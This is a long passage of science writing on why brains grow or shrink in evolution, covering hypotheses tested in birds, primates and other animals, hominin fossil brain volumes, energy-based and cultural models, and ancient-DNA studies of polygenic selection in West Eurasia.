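The expensive brain hypothesis also predicts smaller brains where food regularly runs out, because a brain cannot safely reduce its energy use during a famine. Heldstab and colleagues cite a comparison of 1,104 mammal species in which those that hibernate had smaller brains for their size than related species that do not. Extinct cave bears, which hibernated for long periods, evolved smaller brains, as did dwarf hippos and goats on islands they could not leave when food was scarce. Migratory birds have smaller brains than birds that do not migrate, and the species that fly furthest have the smallest.

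These cases fit the optimum model well. A larger brain was useful enough to evolve in the animals' ancestors, but then its drawbacks grew or its benefits shrank, and selection favoured a smaller one.

Even so, newer groups of vertebrates tend to have larger brains than the groups they came from. This could happen without selection generally favouring larger brains. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould pointed out in 1996 that a trait which starts near its minimum has more room to rise than to fall, so its average will increase even if every lineage changes at random. This could explain much of the rise across all animals. It is less convincing for primates, whose early members already had brains well above the minimum. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* reports a strong upward trend in primates' brain size but none in body size.

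### Intelligence as insurance

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, a large brain benefits an animal mainly by helping it survive changes for which it has no instinct. The biologist Daniel Sol and his colleagues tested this with birds that people had released outside their native range. In 2005 they reported that species with relatively large brains were more likely to establish themselves, and in 2008 they found the same in mammals. They also found that larger-brained birds have lower death rates in the wild.

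The releases are unusually good evidence because the species already differed in brain size before they reached the new environment, so the environment cannot have caused the difference. Large-brained species might still have some other advantage, such as tolerating a wider range of food.

Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) compared over 1,200 bird species in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*. They found that birds had larger brains where the productivity of their habitat varied more. Their reconstruction of the birds' history suggests that brains grew as species moved into more seasonal regions, but large brains may have come first and made species better at moving there.

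A harsh climate doesn't always lead to a large brain. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* gives the example of grouse, which have fairly small brains and live in cold, changeable places all year round. Many grouse survive the winter on buds and conifer needles, which are poor food but easy to find. Among primates, species in more seasonal habitats do not have larger brains. Monkeys with large brains do keep their diet steadier than the seasons around them, so intelligence helps, but lean months also make a large brain harder to support.

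Slow breeding also endangers a population by slowing its recovery from disasters. Isler and van Schaik report that large-brained mammals live longer, but not by enough to make up for having young less often. If disease reduced two populations to 100 animals each, one that grew by 10 per cent a year would be back to 1,000 in about 24 years, while one that grew by 2 per cent would need about 116 years and might meet another disaster first. Isler and van Schaik call the resulting limit on brain size the "gray ceiling", and put it at 600 to 700 cubic centimetres for apes that raise their young without help.

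This limit acts on species rather than individuals. Within a population, the cleverer animals could leave more offspring in every generation, even as the population recovered more slowly from crashes. Selection could then keep raising intelligence until the species died out.

Studies disagree about whether large-brained mammals are more likely to die out. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* reports a higher risk for species with larger brains, smaller bodies and longer generations. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* reports that large brains lowered the risk and large bodies raised it in the extinctions that removed mammoths and many other large mammals. Brain and body size are so closely related that a statistical model has trouble separating their effects, which may account for some of the contradiction. The threats also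 differed, and intelligence may help an animal survive a change of climate but do little for one whose forest has become farmland.

### Groups or fruit

Primates have larger brains than most mammals of their size, and researchers have long disagreed about why. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared 38 genera and found that those living in larger groups had a larger neocortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain, relative to the rest of it. According to the social brain hypothesis, primates needed large brains to keep track of allies and rivals. In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), Alex DeCasien and colleagues studied a larger sample and found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, while no measure of social life made a difference. Fruit is richer in energy than leaves and harder to find.

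Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, showed that such results change easily. The effect of fruit that DeCasien had found was no longer significant when they updated the diet figures, and group size became significant when they used a different set of brain measurements. They then tested every possible combination of six explanations across 40 species, so that each explanation appeared in 32 statistical models.

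| Explanation | Models in which it significantly predicted whole-brain size | Models in which it significantly predicted neocortex size |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fruit in the diet | 26 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Number of females in the group | 4 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

Researchers who linked brain size to social life and those who linked it to diet had partly been using different measures. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) compared 44 published analyses and found that social life was consistently associated with the neocortex and absolute brain size, and diet with relative brain size.

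Social life can also mean several things, including mating system and group size. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, analysed 128 species and found that diet and mating system mattered most. Together with group size, they explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. Brains tended to be larger in species whose males and females live together and have several mates each than in solitary species. Group size had a slight negative effect, which came entirely from lemurs and their relatives. Leaf-eating appeared to reduce brain size more clearly than fruit-eating increased it. Leaf-eaters need large guts, which may leave less energy for the brain, or they may have less use for a good memory.

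Isler and van Schaik offer a way to reconcile the two sides, arguing that nearly all primates would benefit from more social intelligence, so species differ in brain size mostly because some can support a larger brain than others. Lifespan, a steady diet and the weight of newborns together explained 79 per cent of the variation in relative brain size, and adding group size and help with infants raised this only to 82.5 per cent. But because they added the social factors last, any variation that both sets of factors could explain was counted under the first set, so this comparison understates the importance of social life.

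Even if group living enlarges brains, it may not produce general intelligence. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested six species of lemurs and their close relatives. Species that live in larger groups did better on a social task but not on a non-social one. Six species is a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if selection had improved a specialised skill.

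Outside primates, the social explanation has a mixed record. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* reports no link between social life and overall brain size, and notes that bears and weasels are mostly solitary but have relatively large brains. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compares 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. Those living in shallow water or on the sea floor, where food is richer and the surroundings are more complicated, had larger brains, while social life made no difference.

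### Intelligence on separate branches

Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of a similar trait in separate lineages. The great apes are weak evidence of convergence in intelligence, because they inherited much of theirs from ancestors that they shared with humans 5 to 15 million years ago. Capuchin monkeys are better evidence, because they also use tools and invent new ways to feed, although their lineage separated from that of the apes more than 40 million years ago. Lefebvre concludes that high rates of innovation evolved three or four times among primates alone.

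Dolphins and humans last shared an ancestor about 85 million years ago. In 1984 the psychologist Louis Herman reported that a captive dolphin could follow strings of gestures whose meaning depended on their order. For example, it could distinguish an instruction to take a hoop to a ball from one to take the ball to the hoop. Elephants and humans last shared an ancestor roughly 100 million years ago. Joshua Plotnik and colleagues gave pairs of elephants a tray that moved only if both pulled on a rope at the same time, and the elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a partner to arrive.

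Crows and parrots last shared an ancestor with humans 310 million years ago. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, and an African grey parrot named Alex learned to name colours, shapes and quantities up to six. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath showed that ravens would choose a tool for opening a box 17 hours before they could use it. According to Mahon's *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024), the brains of the crow family weigh only 6 to 15 grams, compared with up to 6 kilograms in elephants. But birds' neurons are packed much more tightly than those of mammals.

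The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived about 600 million years ago and probably resembled a flatworm. Octopuses can open jars, and divers in Indonesia have filmed them carrying coconut shell halves across the sea floor to hide in later.

Such feats are easy to overrate. Johan Lind showed in a simulation that simple learning by association could produce the ravens' choices without representing the future. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which *Portia* jumping spiders saw prey from the top of a tower, then had to climb down and walk away from it to reach the right path. The researchers removed the prey in the meantime. With no training and only one trial each, 251 spiders chose the right path and 15 chose the wrong one. *Portia* has a brain that would fit on a pinhead, and it lives by hunting other spiders. It can plan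 a detour because selection favoured that particular skill, so a single impressive result is poor evidence of general intelligence. The case for crows, parrots and apes is stronger because they do well at many unrelated tasks.

### Does human-like intelligence converge?

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that separate lineages repeatedly evolve similar traits. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, and a marsupial much like a wolf evolved in Australia. He thought that large brains and intelligence were among these traits, and that something like a human was almost bound to evolve on a planet like Earth. The crow and dolphin experiments support his argument about intelligence in general, but Mayr and Lineweaver were asking about the kind that builds radio telescopes, and humans are still the only known example of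 that.

Lineweaver's point that birds and dolphins inherited the same basic brain as humans applies less to the octopus, whose brain evolved almost entirely separately. But even the flatworm-like ancestor that octopuses share with humans had nerve cells. Carl Shulman lists three possible explanations for the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once animals have nervous systems. It may be easy to reach the level of a crow but very hard to go further. Or the common ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. This last explanation remains possible because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, observers will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet however unlikely it was.

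Large brains for the animal's size, quick and flexible learning, tool use and the habit of trying new things have evolved repeatedly. Some ingredients of human culture have also evolved more than once. Chimpanzee groups have their own traditions, and parrots, whales and elephants can learn new sounds by imitation. In 2017, Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro found a trace of cumulative culture in homing pigeons. When they repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird of a pair with a newcomer, the routes home became more direct over successive pairs.

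Humans are the only species known to have a language that can express an unlimited range of ideas, and the only one known to have a body of knowledge that keeps growing from one generation to the next. They also have hands that can make what they think of. Almost any species is unique if described in enough detail, so this combination matters less than the fact that no other animal has reached open-ended culture by a different route.

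The absence of other lineages at the human level is only weak evidence that the last step is hard. Suppose that five lineages have each spent 20 million years at about the level of a crow or a dolphin, and that on average one of them would reach the human level in that time. The chance that none would is 37 per cent (e^(−1)). If the step were a thousand times less likely, the chance would be 99.9 per cent. The absence therefore favours the harder step by less than three to one.

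Some of these lineages also face obstacles that have little to do with the quality of their brains. Dolphins, for example, have no hands. Most octopuses live only a year or two, and a mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so her young cannot learn from her.

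## Fossils and explanations of the human brain's growth

Hominins are the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Their skulls record seven million years of change in brain size. In *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023), Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve give these averages for the space inside the skull:

| Species | Years ago | Average volume (ml) | Skulls measured |
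|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.0–1.5 million | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6–1.5 million | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million–110,000 | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 6 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | 175,000–40,000 | 1,415 | 25 |
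| *Homo sapiens*, late Pleistocene | 50,000–12,000 | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, recent | Present | 1,330 | Over 500 |
| *Homo naledi* | 300,000 | 512 | 2 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000–50,000 | 426 | 1 |

Chimpanzee brains average about 405 ml, so hominins had roughly ape-sized brains for their first three or four million years. Brain volume then more than tripled. Stone tools were not enough to start this growth. Tattersall and colleagues credit australopiths, the small-brained hominins of that period, with making the first stone tools before 2.8 million years ago, but australopith brains grew little if at all afterwards.

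*Homo naledi* in South Africa and *Homo floresiensis* on the Indonesian island of Flores had brains less than 40 per cent of the present human size, while hominins with much larger brains lived elsewhere. Mahon describes *H. floresiensis* as about a metre tall and able to make sophisticated tools. Tattersall and colleagues think that both lineages had always had small brains. Others think that *H. floresiensis* descended from *H. erectus* and shrank on Flores, as hippos and goats have on other islands. Either way, selection did not enlarge the brain in every hominin.

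*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) merged 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils. Brain size hardly changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, increased until 1.5 million years ago, hardly changed again until 700,000 years ago, and then increased until near the end of the last ice age.

Over the whole period, the brain grew by an average of about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. With a heritability of 0.5, the breeder's equation gives a selection differential of 0.0002 standard deviations, a hundredth of the weak selection in the first section's example. Gingerich estimates that the typical change from one generation to the next was about 0.15 standard deviations, over a thousand times the long-run rate. Nearly all of the short-term change must therefore have cancelled out.

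### Growth within species

The averages do not show whether larger-brained individuals left more offspring than others of their species. They could also have risen because large-brained species outlasted small-brained ones, while each species stayed the same. Gould and another palaeontologist, Niles Eldredge, took this view. In their theory of punctuated equilibrium, species change quickly when they form and hardly at all afterwards.

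*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 285 skulls. The researchers split each skull's age into the average age of its species and the skull's difference from that average, to separate change within a species from differences between early and late species. Because many skulls have uncertain dates or disputed species names, they made 1,000 versions of the data, choosing at random among the plausible dates and names, and used a range of possible family trees.

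Brains grew over time within species. Once the analysis allowed for body size, it found no additional trend from earlier to later species. Each species continued from the relative brain size its predecessor reached. Growth was slow in early species, faster in later ones and fastest in Neanderthals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) also found that the growth of brain size relative to body size accelerated.

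Body size is the weak point of Püschel's analysis. No weight estimate existed for 184 of the 285 skulls, so the team gave them weights drawn at random from the range for their species. These random weights would hide any tendency for the heavier members of a species to have larger brains. If a species also grew heavier over time, some of its brain growth may have come with a larger body. But another way of filling in the missing weights gave similar results, and brain and body size are only weakly related within living primate species.

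Tattersall and colleagues think the fossil record shows that brain size stayed stable for long periods, and that most increases coincided with the arrival of new species. East African skulls from about 1.8 million to 900,000 years ago show no consistent growth. Skulls from Java do show growth, from an average of 917 ml at one of the oldest sites to 1,148 ml at the youngest, but the youngest skulls may belong to a separate species, which would make the increase evidence for a jump between species.

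The choice of species names probably doesn't reverse the overall result. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026) cites an analysis in which Andrew Du and colleagues attributed 64 to 88 per cent of the growth to change within lineages, depending on how many species they recognised. Long pauses are also compatible with growth within species, if the growth happened between them.

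*Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (Hubbe and Harvati, 2026) presents evidence against the idea that directional selection enlarged the human brain. The study compared 63 fossil skulls and 24 recent ones with six models of evolution. Random change and stasis fitted the size and shape of the braincase better than steady directional selection. For braincase size in the lineage leading to *Homo sapiens*, stasis received 84 per cent of the statistical support and directional selection 0.1 per cent.

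Yet the braincase grew considerably between early *Homo* and *H. heidelbergensis*, so the test was probably too weak to detect a trend. Each lineage contained only five or six groups of fossils, and the method penalises directional selection because it is a more complicated model. Hubbe and Harvati acknowledge that they could have missed shorter episodes of selection. Gingerich, who divided his fossils into 28 time intervals, could rule out random change during both periods of growth.

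### Have human brains shrunk?

Tattersall and colleagues report that average brain volume fell from 1,499 ml in late Pleistocene *Homo sapiens* to 1,330 ml today. They call this a reduction of 12.7 per cent, but it is 11.3 per cent; the earlier brains were 12.7 per cent larger than today's. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the loss at about 10 per cent, or one standard deviation, in the last 10,000 years. That is 0.0025 standard deviations per generation, more than 20 times as fast as the long-run growth.

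In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated the decline in human brain size to about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people needed less brain power of their own once they could rely on the knowledge of a large society. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the same data a year later and found no decline. They objected that very few of the skulls came from the period when it had supposedly happened.

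The late Pleistocene average is also uncertain, because it comes from 29 skulls. Men's brains are about 140 ml larger than women's, so a sample with too many men would exaggerate the decline. But even an all-male sample would average only about 70 ml more than one with equal numbers of men and women. People also had larger bodies then, but *Shrunken Social Brains?* reports that brains shrank more than the change in body size would explain. Brains have probably shrunk somewhat since the ice age, but it is unclear when.

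A smaller brain doesn't necessarily mean less intelligence. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that thinking in symbols, which they link to the invention of language, uses less brain tissue than the older kind of thinking did. Nobody has a way to test this on skulls, and skulls can't show whether people's genes changed or only their diet and health. That second limit is one reason to look at ancient DNA.

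### The burden of a large brain

A kilogram of brain uses about 313 megajoules a year, compared with 30 for a kilogram of most other tissue, according to figures in González-Forero (2024), *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*. A brain of 1.3 kilograms therefore needs roughly 270 kilocalories a day, a fifth to a quarter of an adult's resting energy use.

The brain uses a much larger share of the body's resting energy in children than in adults, because children have nearly adult-sized brains in small bodies. In 2014 Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated that this share is about two-thirds at around age five. The body grows very slowly at that age and faster later, when the brain needs less energy.

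Large heads also make birth harder. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* lists changes to the female pelvis and a pregnancy that ends early by primate standards among the disadvantages of the larger brain. According to *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain*, a newborn chimpanzee's brain is about 150 ml, over a third of its adult size. A human newborn's brain is less than 30 per cent of its adult size, so more of its growth takes place after birth, while other people feed the child.

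*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) cites estimates that chimpanzees' brains reach adult size between the ages of two and five. Human brains reach at least 90 per cent of adult size by the age of five to seven, and scans suggest that their volume peaks only at about 12.

Isler and van Schaik estimated that apes that raise their young without help cannot evolve brains larger than 600 to 700 ml, a limit they called the "gray ceiling". Hominins passed this limit between *H. habilis* and *H. ergaster*. If their argument is right, mothers were already getting help with their children more than 1.5 million years ago.

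### A model based on energy

Any explanation of the human brain's growth has to show why its benefits outweighed this burden in hominins but not in other apes. In 2018 González-Forero and Andy Gardner published a model that predicts brain size in kilograms, which most models of brain evolution can't do. The model calculated only where evolution would end up, but González-Forero extended it in 2024 to follow the change from one mutation to the next.

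The model contains only females, which reproduce without mating. Each has three kinds of tissue: her brain, her mature ovarian follicles (the sacs about to release an egg), and the rest of her body. At every tenth of a year up to age 47, separate genes control how much of her energy for growth goes to each kind, which makes 1,410 genes in all.

Her energy supply depends on her body size and her skill at getting food. She uses this energy first to maintain her existing tissue and uses the rest to grow. Half of the energy her brain uses goes into learning and remembering skills, so a larger brain supports more skill.

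She uses her skills in four kinds of challenge: looking for food alone, looking for food with a partner, competing with one other female, and joining a partner to compete with another pair. More skill brings in more energy, but each addition helps less than the one before.

The number of offspring a woman has is proportional to the mass of her follicles, and her chance of surviving from one age to the next is fixed. A mutation spreads if it gives her more offspring over her lifetime. A girl who puts more energy into her brain has less for her follicles and becomes fertile later, but as an adult she is better at getting food and can support more follicles. Brains get larger over the generations if the offspring gained in adulthood outnumber those lost by becoming fertile later.

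González-Forero reproduced the adult brain and body sizes of six species of *Homo* and, less accurately, of *Australopithecus afarensis*. Between species, he changed only the mix of challenges, how quickly the returns to skill diminished, and how partners combined their skills. The mix that best fitted *Homo sapiens* was 60 per cent solitary challenges, 30 per cent cooperation and 10 per cent competition between pairs. When he put females with australopith-like genes into these conditions, their brains evolved from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms and their bodies from about 30 to 50 kilograms.

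This growth occurred because females faced more challenges from the environment and the returns to skill diminished more slowly. González-Forero interprets the slower decline as a possible effect of cumulative culture, because someone who has learned everything she could discover alone can keep learning from other people. But the model doesn't represent culture, so his evidence for its role is the slower decline itself.

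Social life did not produce a human-sized brain in the 2018 model. Cooperation made brains smaller, because a female could rely on her partner's skill instead of developing her own. Competition set off arms races like those in the model of rivals described earlier, but these arms races did not settle at a human-sized brain and body because large brains used too much energy.

### Selection on follicles, not brains

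Selection in this model does not act directly on brain size. If two females have the same number of follicles at every age, the one with the larger brain has no advantage. Larger brains evolve because mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life. This is indirect selection, as when selection for memory also improves reasoning.

The genetic link between brain size and follicle number depends on how the animal develops. A larger brain goes with fewer follicles early in life, when brain and follicles compete for energy, and with more follicles later. The link also depends on a species' starting point. The conditions that produced human-sized brains in the descendants of large-bodied ancestors made the brain disappear altogether in the descendants of small-bodied ones.

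González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the human brain in the model a "spandrel", Gould and Richard Lewontin's term for a by-product of selection on something else. They add that a spandrel can be useful, but the word is still misleading here, because the brain obtains the food that supports the follicles. By the same definition, a cheetah's speed would be a by-product if it helped the cheetah reproduce only by letting it catch food.

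The absence of direct selection in González-Forero's model follows from its assumptions that survival is constant and that only follicles directly affect fertility. If skilled females in the model escaped predators more often, as large-brained female guppies did, selection would act directly on skill. In 2016 Grabowski instead assumed that selection acted directly on brain and body size, and concluded that selection for larger brains had driven the growth of both. Neither result establishes which traits selection acted on in real hominins.

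If the brain grew mainly through indirect selection, that would help explain why such growth is rare. Selection for fertility acts on every species, so hominins would have differed in how closely brain growth, food and later fertility were connected. The same selection could also make brains smaller if food stopped depending on skill.

A stable brain size need not be the best one either. In the model, a slightly smaller brain would eventually have raised fitness when its effects through other traits are counted. But brain size stayed the same because no available mutation could reduce it without making something else worse.

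González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite genetic evidence for a link between brains and fertility. Genes associated with skull shape are especially active in the female reproductive system, many of the same genes are active in the brain and the testis, and some mutations involved in male reproduction can cause abnormally large heads. This is weak support for the model, in which different genes control the growth of the brain and the follicles, and the two become linked only because a skilled female gets more food. Genes that affect both organs directly would link them in a different way.

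The model's emphasis on development does not require a new theory of evolution, although González-Forero and Gómez-Robles say they agree with scientists who want an "extended evolutionary synthesis". In *Evolving a Field*, Roseman and Auerbach (2026) reply to those scientists that standard evolutionary theory has included work on development since the 1960s.

### Culture and social life

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, modelled learning from others explicitly. They propose that selection enlarged brains because brains store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal discovers it or copies it. In their simulations, a larger brain raises an animal's risk of death and useful knowledge lowers it. Knowledge also allows groups to grow, and larger groups give each animal more knowledge to learn. Brain size and group size can therefore rise together,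 as Dunbar found in primates, even if animals don't need larger brains to track allies and rivals.

Usually this growth stops. But in a narrow range of conditions, including very accurate copying, cumulative culture begins, and selection favours still larger brains to hold the growing stock of knowledge. Muthukrishna and colleagues call this the cumulative cultural brain hypothesis. Their model represents culture much better than González-Forero's does, but it measures brains in arbitrary units, so it can't predict whether a brain will weigh 1.3 kilograms or 3.

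In *Runaway brain-culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, Markov and Markov (2020) point out that almost any skill could drive such coevolution if it is mentally demanding, has to be copied accurately and helps its owner reproduce. Toolmaking and learned ways of outwitting rivals would both qualify. This makes cultural and social explanations compatible, but the cultural explanation becomes harder to refute because it fits so many possible histories.

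González-Forero's results do not rule out social explanations either. The cooperating females in his model combine their skills, but they do not have to remember who cheated them or work out what a partner wants, which are the tasks the social brain hypothesis is about. The recent decline in brain size, if it is real, is harder for that hypothesis to explain. *Shrunken Social Brains?* notes that farming brought people into ever larger groups, which on that hypothesis should have enlarged their brains or at least kept them from shrinking.

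The 800,000-year pause in brain growth is a problem for any runaway process, social or cultural, because feedback should not stop for that long once it has started. Cumulative culture fits the later period of growth best. González-Forero needed slowly diminishing returns only for *H. heidelbergensis*, Neanderthals and *H. sapiens*, and the complexity of stone tools suggests that cumulative culture began at about the time of *H. heidelbergensis*. The growth between 2.0 and 1.5 million years ago probably needs another explanation, such as a better diet or more difficult foraging.

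Ben-Dor and Barkai argue that a single change, such as the invention of cooking, cannot explain brain growth that continued for two million years. They suggest that hominins faced a problem that kept getting harder, because they had to hunt smaller and smaller prey as the largest animals became scarce. But if Gingerich is right that nearly all the growth happened in two periods, two separate changes might explain it just as well.

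### Testing the explanations

The close match with adult brain and body sizes is weaker evidence for González-Forero's model than it looks. Of the model's 26 parameters, 12 come from measurements, such as the energy use of brain tissue. But he chose each species' mix of challenges by searching for the one that best matched its brain and body size, so he could adjust three numbers to fit those two.

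The path from small brains to large ones is a better test of the model, since he did not fit the model to it. If each mutation takes 500 generations to spread, the simulated *H. sapiens* brain takes roughly as long to evolve as the real one did. But the simulated *H. heidelbergensis* reaches its full brain size in about 1.1 million years, roughly half the time estimated from fossils. The simulated *H. habilis* brain swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling. Some of these errors may arise because the simulation changes the conditions all at once.

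Fossil children could provide another test of the model, which predicts that brains reached adult size at the age of two or three in *H. habilis*, seven or eight in *H. erectus*, about 11 in *H. heidelbergensis*, and over 12 in Neanderthals and *H. sapiens*. Growth lines in teeth show a child's age at death, so researchers can compare its brain size with an adult's, but few children's skulls survive. The model also predicts that the brains of living children grow in spurts. Averages over many children would hide these spurts, so researchers would have to scan the same children repeatedly.

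The predicted mix of challenges is much harder to check, because archaeologists have no way to measure how much of their food-getting effort Neanderthals and *H. sapiens* spent on solitary challenges. In the model, the share is 80 per cent for Neanderthals and 60 per cent for *H. sapiens*.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles propose running many versions of the model and keeping those that best match the fossils. This is now practical because one run takes about four minutes instead of three days. The most useful addition would be a version in which skill improves survival as well as food supply. If that version matched the fossils equally well, brain sizes and growth rates alone could not show whether selection on intelligence was direct or indirect.

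## Genetic evidence of recent selection in humans

DNA from old bones shows which gene variants became more common over time, and geneticists can compare those changes with the traits the variants are associated with in living people.

The usual tool is a polygenic score. Geneticists read the DNA of a large group of living people at millions of places where people differ. They then test whether those with a particular variant do better on intelligence tests, for example, or stay in school longer. The size of the difference becomes the variant's weight, w. Everyone has zero, one or two copies, n, of each variant, so a person's score is

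score = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + …

Each genetic variant in a score for educational attainment has a very small weight. *Genetic Variation Associated with Differential Educational Attainment in Adults* (2014) describes an early study of 126,559 people, in which each copy of the strongest variant was associated with about one additional month of schooling. The score combining the variants explained about 2 per cent of the variation in schooling. Later scores, which use data from millions of people, explain more of the variation but still leave most of it unexplained.

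The average score can change a lot while the frequency of each variant changes very little. If a score adds up 1,000 variants of equal weight, each with a frequency of 50 per cent, people have on average 1,000 of a possible 2,000 favourable copies, with a standard deviation of about 22. Selection can then raise the average by three-quarters of a standard deviation by adding about 17 copies per person, which means raising each variant's frequency from 50 to 50.8 per cent.

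### How ancestry can look like selection

Small errors in the weights add up in the same way. Suppose that northern Europeans are taller than southern Europeans only because they eat better. Any variant that happens to be slightly more common in the north will then appear to increase height. Across thousands of variants these errors are all in the same direction, so the score will wrongly show northerners to be genetically taller. Geneticists call this population stratification.

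A very similar error occurred with real data. For years geneticists believed that selection had recently made northern Europeans taller, but two studies in 2019 traced all or nearly all of the evidence to stratification, as the geneticist Sasha Gusev recounts in The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*. Height is one of the easier traits to study. Gusev cites a comparison of ordinary studies with studies of relatives, which suggests that about 10 per cent of the measured genetic effect on height is spurious, against more than 60 per cent for cognitive performance.

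Migration makes ancient DNA even harder to interpret. About 4,500 years ago, herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea spread across Europe and contributed 40 to 80 per cent of the ancestry of later populations. This changed the frequency of nearly every genetic variant, whether or not the variant affected fitness. Anyone who simply compared polygenic scores from before and after the migration would mistake its effects for selection.

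### A steady trend in ancient genomes

Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, tried to separate selection from migration. They analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, together with 6,438 modern people. For polygenic scores, they fitted the equation

y = α + γt + g + e

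Here y is a person's score and t is when that person lived. The term g allows people with similar ancestry to have similar scores, α is a constant and e is random variation. The coefficient γ is the change in score over time that ancestry does not explain, measured in standard deviations per 10,000 years.

David Reich, who led the research, explains the reasoning in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*. He treats the past as a set of small populations, each fairly isolated for a few hundred years between migrations. If the same variants become more common in Britain, Hungary and Italy during these periods of isolation, selection is a better explanation than chance.

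The researchers applied a similar test to single variants and found 479 that selection had very probably made more or less common. The largest previous count was 21. Many of the 479 affect immunity. Selection explained only about 2 per cent of all changes in frequency, but culture had clearly not ended it. Variants linked to behaviour were not especially common among the 479, which is expected if each has too small an effect for the test to detect.

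The polygenic score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations in 10,000 years, with a standard error of 0.12. The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63 and the score for household income by 1.12. Most of the change happened before about 2,000 years ago. Reich says that the intelligence score rose fastest between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, at a rate of two standard deviations per 10,000 years. That rate would add 0.4 standard deviations in those 2,000 years, more than half of the total rise.

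Ten thousand years is about 345 generations of 29 years, so the increase averaged 0.002 standard deviations per generation. A score depends only on DNA, so its heritability is practically 1 and the selection differential was also about 0.002. People one standard deviation above the average score would have needed only 0.2 per cent more surviving children than average, or 2.004 instead of 2. Selection was much weaker than in the first section's example, where the average rose by 0.01 per generation. The average score still rose about 20 times as fast as hominin brains grew over the long run, with each measured in its own standard deviations.

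The rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score corresponds to a smaller rise in intelligence. If a score explains 5 per cent of the variance in test results, people one standard deviation apart on the score differ on average by √0.05, or 0.22, standard deviations in their results. The rise would then correspond to 0.17 standard deviations of intelligence, or 2.5 IQ points, assuming that the variants had the same effects in the Bronze Age as they have in modern Britain. But selection for intelligence would also have favoured variants that the score leaves out, so the total genetic change could have been larger.

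### Testing for a false trend

Akbari and colleagues first checked whether their method would reproduce the mistake about height. The height score showed a very large trend over time, but the trend was no longer significant once they corrected for ancestry.

The best evidence that the trend is real comes from repeating the analysis with weights for schooling from East Asian studies instead of European ones. The two regions have had largely separate population histories, so an error caused by differences between northern and southern Europeans should not recur in East Asian data. The variants associated with longer schooling in East Asia had also tended to become more common in ancient Europe and the Near East. A link that strong would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

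The researchers also used weights from family studies. Children inherit a random half of each parent's DNA, so genetic differences between siblings are unrelated to the family's ancestry or wealth. With these weights the schooling score again rose, but the evidence was much weaker, with P values between 0.016 and 0.029 on three overlapping tests. The researchers concentrated on schooling in both checks because the studies of schooling were larger than those of intelligence tests.

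Other geneticists accept the results for single variants more readily than those for polygenic scores. Zimmer (2026), in The New York Times, quotes Gusev as saying the findings "still require a leap of faith". Iain Mathieson, who led an earlier search for selection in Reich's laboratory, told Zimmer he was "less convinced" by the evidence for polygenic selection. Gusev's newsletter also cites a 2025 study that detected European stratification in schooling weights even when researchers applied them to ancient DNA. That is a good reason to distrust results that depend on European weights, but it does not explain the East Asian result.

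### What selection may have favoured

Genetic scores for intelligence and schooling are named after traits measured in modern people. These names can be misleading about selection in the Bronze Age, when there were no intelligence tests and almost nobody went to school. For example, variants associated with smoking became rarer over 10,000 years, but Europeans have smoked tobacco for only about 460, so selection must have acted on something else that those variants do.

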